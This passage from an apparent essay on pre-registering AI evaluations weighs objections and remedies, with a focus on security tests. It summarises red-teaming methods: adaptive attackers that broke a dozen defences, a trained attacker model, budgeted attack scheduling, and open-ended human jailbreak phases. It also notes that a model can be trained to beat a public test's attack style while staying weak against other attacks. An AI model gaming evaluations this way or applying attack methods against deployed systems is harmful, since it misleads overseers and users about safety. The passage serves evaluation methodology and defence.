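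Those sections do recommend several things that a registered plan would contain. Evaluators should define what they are measuring in advance, record every change they make to a prompt and its effect on the results, and keep a list of the settings they discarded. They should also divide the test items into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. An evaluator who did all this would leave a good record of the search, but could still choose the threshold for "vulnerable" after seeing the final score.

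The guidance applies only to existing automated tests, mainly tests of capability. The network excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents, and tests of how models tend to behave, which together include most of the security evaluations discussed so far. It also excludes the interpretation of results, where most reclassification happens.

In January 2026 the US standards agency published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark evaluations that the network's guidance builds on. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The announcement does not mention pre-registration, though NIST invites readers to point out important missing practices.

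*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims. It says that developers can currently have a strong influence on the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such information. An evaluator may therefore follow a registered plan exactly and still be unable to publish an unwelcome result. A public registration would at least show that the assessment had begun.

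### How many evaluations have a registered plan?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database that combines about 102,000 AI test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The database has a field for a link to a pre-registration, and that field was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks.

This does not mean that nobody registers evaluations. The database takes most of its information automatically from existing collections of benchmark descriptions and test results, whose published lists of fields don't include one for a registered plan. The database's own field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was also at 0.0%. That field depends on someone volunteering the information, and the pre-registration field probably does too. The database also has entries for benchmarks, while researchers usually register a particular study, and hundreds of studies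 may use the same benchmark.

The more basic gaps in the database are better evidence about current practice. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the limit on response length for 95.6%. Reuel and colleagues also found that, in 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none. Registering a temperature would be of little use if the report then omitted the one used, because readers could not tell whether the evaluator had kept to the plan.

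Many researchers describe their 2026 studies as pre-registered, including Gringras, Ferrel, Zhang, Chang and colleagues, Naboulsi and Leong. But they record their plans in very different ways. Thomas and colleagues filed their plan with a public registry, while *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* relies on a git commit, whose date an author can set. Counting abstracts that use the word "pre-registered" would therefore overstate how many plans an outsider can verify.

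Such a count would also lack a denominator, because evaluators don't have to disclose that they had no plan, and companies don't have to disclose internal evaluations at all. Drug trials had the same problem until journals began to require registration.

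## What are the objections to pre-registering evaluations?

Several objections to pre-registering AI evaluations start from how much faster AI experiments are than drug trials. An AI experiment can take seconds, so researchers can run it privately to see the result before registering it. That is impractical for a drug trial, which takes years and costs millions. Other objections concern attackers, secrecy and models that become unavailable.

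### Cheap experiments and shared code

Pre-registration may have little benefit when experiments are cheap and quick to run. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) used GPT-3 in place of human subjects in economics experiments, which cost about $50 in total. Horton thought that registries work for experiments on people because each experiment has a substantial fixed cost. When one costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, Horton wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Horton thought a more realistic safeguard would be "push button" experiments that anyone can copy, alter slightly and run again.

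Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that something else has to limit a search once cost no longer does. She compares AI experiments to meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies. Reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing, yet registering meta-analyses is now widely endorsed because researchers have so much freedom in choosing which studies to include. The comparison is a good argument that cheap research needs registration, but it doesn't show that registration works, since researchers doing a meta-analysis can also read the studies before they register.

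In a February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning now accept that researchers can easily try many prompts and report only the favourable results, and they have removed the remark about thirty seconds from the conclusion. They still propose public code and repeated testing as remedies. In one experiment, the model judges whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the prompt into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten variants with other goods and events, plus ten more designed to change the answer. Because GPT-4 wrote the variants, the researchers only partly controlled the wording.

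Vaccaro replies that public code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the prompts and models that the researcher tried and abandoned. It also leaves the checking to reviewers with deadlines and to other researchers, who have to pay for the runs. Vaccaro is right about hidden searches, but a researcher can register one prompt, follow the plan exactly and still get a result that vanishes when the wording changes. Testing variants of the prompt catches this problem, which registration misses. The two safeguards work well together if researchers state in the plan how they will produce the variants and commit to reporting all of them.

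### Running the study first

*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), which proposes pre-registration for natural language processing (NLP), concedes that nothing stops a dishonest researcher from registering a study that is already finished. It says that at some point researchers "just have to trust each other to do the right thing".

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) responded with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, much of it a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart imagines Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers to test two hypotheses, that compassion resides in the heart and that thought resides in the brain. Hippocrates sees that only the second holds up and registers only that one, so the failed hypothesis never appears in any record. Zeny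 answers that he should have registered before collecting data. Socart replies that most NLP studies reuse existing data, so under that rule each dataset could support only one registered study.

Anyone can examine a released model before writing a plan to evaluate its safety. Thomas and colleagues therefore think that ordinary pre-registration cannot protect such studies, and propose registering a plan for a model that does not exist yet. This safeguard stopped at least 60% of false results even when a researcher strategically chose which configuration to register.

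That protocol can't help with models already in use, but a partial answer is to make the exact run impossible to rehearse. Many experiments depend on random seeds, the numbers that determine which items a program samples or how a model's training begins. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of a program that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws, took its seeds from the hash of an earlier registration so that the researchers could not pick favourable ones. But they knew that hash before they wrote the new plan, and could have worked out the seeds in advance. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the hash of the registered protocol with randomness generated after registration.

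Unpredictable seeds reduce the risk of a result that depends on a lucky sample, but they don't stop evaluators from using what they have already learned about the models. In the earlier example, the evaluator took the threshold from Monday's private run. An unpredictable seed would not have helped, because the gap at 25% would probably reappear with a new random sample of attacks. Disclosing pilot runs or having an outsider set the threshold addresses this problem more directly.

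Honest researchers can also see results too early. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers planned to keep all results hidden until sixty training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it ended. They therefore saw outcomes before they corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 and before they reached a verdict. An outside archive had held the decision rules since before the runs, so readers can confirm that the rules stayed the same, but they have to trust the researchers that early results did not influence anything else.

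### One configuration among thousands

A registered test usually fixes one prompt, one temperature and one scoring rule. Even a researcher who follows the plan perfectly may learn little about the thousands of other reasonable configurations. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and proposes registering a set of models, prompts and settings, along with the rule for combining the results.

The rule for combining results can matter as much as the set of prompts tested. Suppose attacks on a model succeed in 4%, 9% and 32% of runs under three registered system prompts. With a threshold of 25%, the model is resistant if the rule uses the average, which is 15%, but vulnerable if it uses the worst case. A company that will use only the first prompt needs the 4% figure, while the 32% figure is more relevant if attackers can seek out the weakest deployment.

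Registering all 216 versions of the test counted earlier would require separate runs for only nine combinations, three prompts at three temperatures each. The evaluator can apply the other rules to stored replies, as long as the records include every retry and repeated attempt. Someone still has to choose which prompts belong in the set, and a narrow choice can make a fragile result look robust, though readers can see what the evaluator left out.

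### Discovery and the cost of being wrong

Socart mainly worries that registration favours research with predictable answers. He cites a study of multilingual BERT, an early language model. The study found that knowledge learned in one language carried over to others, even across scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed these findings beforehand. Zeny replies that exploratory work would not need a plan. But Socart says that if registered studies become easier to publish, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses, which Zeny would welcome.

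Vaccaro gives a reply similar to Zeny's first and adds that a surprising result becomes more credible if a registered follow-up confirms it. Registering a plan also doesn't stop researchers from exploring their data. Gringras found the missing answer options during a registered study, by investigating a result not predicted in the plan. The concern about careers is harder to answer, because an "exploratory" label will discourage people if reviewers treat it as a sign of poor work.

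A related objection, from Søgaard and colleagues, is that a team could publicly register an idea just to claim it, and others might then avoid the idea even if the first team never finished. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would let researchers keep a plan private until the study is done, and would publish independent studies of the same question. Private plans would not deter other teams, but they would also stop teams from learning what others are doing. This is a small loss for safety evaluations, because a second team's result is often worth having.

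Søgaard and colleagues recommend registration only for confirmatory research where society can tolerate little risk, such as work on medical or legal systems. Elsewhere in NLP, they argue, experiments are quick to repeat and mistakes are soon corrected, so the discoveries lost to extra checks would outweigh the false ones prevented. By that standard, an evaluation that helps decide whether to release a model is a strong candidate for registration, because mistakes could harm users and outsiders often can't repeat the test when the attacks or the model are private. A researcher looking for new kinds of failure in a small open model has a much better case for not registering.

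### Attackers who adapt

Søgaard and colleagues also observe that negative results need more evidence than positive ones. One success shows that a technique can work, but showing that it never works means ruling out every setting. The same applies in security, where one successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but failed attacks don't prove that it will hold, however many there are.

A pre-registered list of attacks is a poor substitute for a real attacker, who studies the defence and changes tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to the defence fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences, and argues that fixed or low-budget attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. Pre-registration could make this worse by making a weak test look rigorous.

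Fixing the attacks still helps make comparisons between defences fair. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests every defence on the same tasks with the same attacks, so that none faces a stronger attack than another. It leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns, so its scores can rank defences against the attacks it includes but can't show how well any defence would withstand a determined attacker.

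An evaluator can register how the attacker adapts instead of registering each attack. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a frozen library of 30 known attacks and a formula that decides which to try first. After each harmful request, the software updates its record of which attacks worked, and uses the new record only for later requests. Two defences may face the attacks in a different order, but the library and the method of learning are the same for both. However, this attacker can't invent new attacks.

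The registered budget can also change which attacker looks more dangerous. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of selecting an attack, one that takes the defence into account and one that ignores it. On Qwen 3.8, ignoring the defence produced the higher measured risk when the attacker had a budget of four trial measurements to guide the choice (0.034 against 0.018). With sixteen, taking the defence into account produced the higher risk (0.044 against 0.037). On two other models, taking the defence into account was clearly better at every budget, so the budget changed the order only where the results were close.

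Finding no successful attack in a fixed number of attempts is also weak evidence that more attempts would fail. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a pre-registered test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

A registered search procedure also doesn't ensure varied attacks. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another and rewarded the attacker only for success. After twelve training iterations against a fixed defender, attacks on the same target behaviour differed from one another 49.6% as much as they had before training. When Tava also retrained the defender along the way, the figure was 89.1%. Each condition had only one run, so the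 exact figures may not hold up, but they show how an attacker can follow its planned procedure exactly while its attacks become less varied.

Registering the budget and the search procedure therefore answers part of the objection. It allows an adaptive attacker and makes the comparison between defences fair, but the result applies only to attackers of that kind with that budget. To look for worse failures, the evaluator can add an open-ended phase in which people attack the system however they like. A successful attack from this phase counts even though it was not registered, because others can verify that it worked, but its success rate needs to be measured again in a new test. If the attackers tried hundreds of ideas and kept the best, part of the chosen attack's apparent strength is luck, as it is with the apparent weakness of models chosen because they failed a screening test.

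The abstract should report the two phases separately. For example, it could say, "Attacks succeeded in 4% of runs under the registered budget, and human attackers later found a method that succeeded in 60% of new runs." This gives readers both a fair comparison and a warning. If the abstract reported only the 4%, following the plan would have made the system look safer than the evaluator knew it was.

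### Training for a public test

The form used for Reuel and colleagues' database includes a question about whether an evaluation's developers published a verifiable plan before building it, covering what it would measure, the types of task and how they would select them. One objection to publishing such a plan is that a company can read it and train its model on similar tasks before the test. In a test of prompt injection, for example, users benefit if this training makes the model more resistant to prompt injection in general, but the score becomes misleading if the model improves against the test's style of attack and stays weak against others.

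Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by publishing only part of the plan. The hypothesis, thresholds, number of runs and rules for exclusions reveal little that a developer could train on. Evaluators can keep the attacks secret and publish only a hash of them, as in the specimen protocol. If even the subject of the test is sensitive, the evaluator can seal the whole plan and release it with the results. A sealed plan gets no public comments, though, so an independent reviewer should read it beforehand. The evaluator also needs to set the release date in advance, or an unwelcome result could remain sealed with its plan.

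Attacks are harder to keep secret once the test begins. If the developer hosts the model, the evaluator has to send the attacks to the developer's servers, where the company may be able to store them. The safest assumption is that an attack is no longer secret after its first use.

*HydroJEV* (2026) shows how an evaluator can work within that limit. It tests a program for distinguishing cyber-attacks on water networks from ordinary faults. In each main round, the researchers froze the hypotheses and analysis code before generating the hidden test cases. The analysis script ran once and could not overwrite its output. After each round, the test cases became development data for later rounds. The researchers made one exception, reusing the second round's cases to compare seven language models.

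For a security evaluator, this means writing new attacks for every round, which is expensive if people write them by hand. New attacks may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower success rate doesn't always mean the models have improved. Running the new attacks on last year's models too would show whether the newer models are more resistant, if the old models are still available.

### Models that change or disappear

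A critic could reasonably object that it isn't worth spending weeks perfecting a plan for a model that may be withdrawn before the plan is carried out. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured eight hosted model variants, and the provider withdrew four of them about a month later, on 15 July 2026. Nobody can now run the study as specified.

Models can change even between the planning of an evaluation and its run. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) registered a comparison of code written by five language models. One provider retired a planned model before the first call, and another changed its flagship model on the day of the run. Two models did not accept the registered temperature of 0 and ran at the provider's default. The plan had a rule for replacing models, which left the researchers less room to pick a convenient substitute for the retired one. No rule could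 have made a provider accept the registered temperature, and the researchers list the temperature among their deviations.

Replacement rules keep evaluators honest, but a study that replaces a model no longer measures everything it set out to measure. If model C disappears and model E takes its place, the evaluator learns nothing more about C. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* advises evaluators to treat the raw outputs as the main record, date every measurement, and present a ranking as a dated document. To detect silent changes to a model, an evaluator could also register a small set of prompts to run at the start and end of the test. If the results differed greatly, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that the model had changed.

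Horton is less troubled by withdrawn models, since laboratory experiments on people don't guarantee that the same people will be available for a replication either. The comparison works for claims about language models in general, because one model can replace another. But a finding that a particular assistant is safe to deploy applies only to the version tested, so a new version needs a new test. The evaluator can still reuse the old plan's thresholds and scoring rules, since they were chosen without seeing the new model's results.

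### A registry for AI safety experiments

Aaron Scher considered a dedicated registry in a short blog post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their protocols in advance, ideally to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the result. This could spare others from repeating failed ideas, but Scher concluded that the registry did not seem "like a very good idea", given what it would require and its chances of success.

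Many objections concern people's time. Someone has to review the submissions, because others learn little from a failed experiment if it was run badly, and the people best able to review them may have more valuable work to do. Writing up a null result also takes effort, and researchers gain little from it if their colleagues don't respect the journal that publishes it. Unless many researchers took part, a registry would be too incomplete to show what others had already tried, and some safety work would stay private anyway.

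Scher also worries that a registry could lead people to dangerous research. Listing the research draws attention to it, but omitting it leaves gaps that a newcomer could notice and fill. Registering a plan and then publishing nothing may also reveal something about the findings. Scher questions how much weight the concern about gaps deserves, because it would also apply to any clear overview of the field.

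Most of these drawbacks come from combining a registry with a journal. An evaluator can file a plan on the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted without waiting for reviewers, and van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience this adds little work, particularly where an ethics board already requires a description of the study. A security evaluation will add more work because its plan also has to specify an attacker, a budget and rules for lost models.

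Even if registration is easy, researchers have little incentive to write up a study that finds nothing, since few people may want to read it. Scher suggests two less expensive measures: small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers. These don't require a new registry, but they wouldn't reveal which studies went unpublished, as a public list of plans could.
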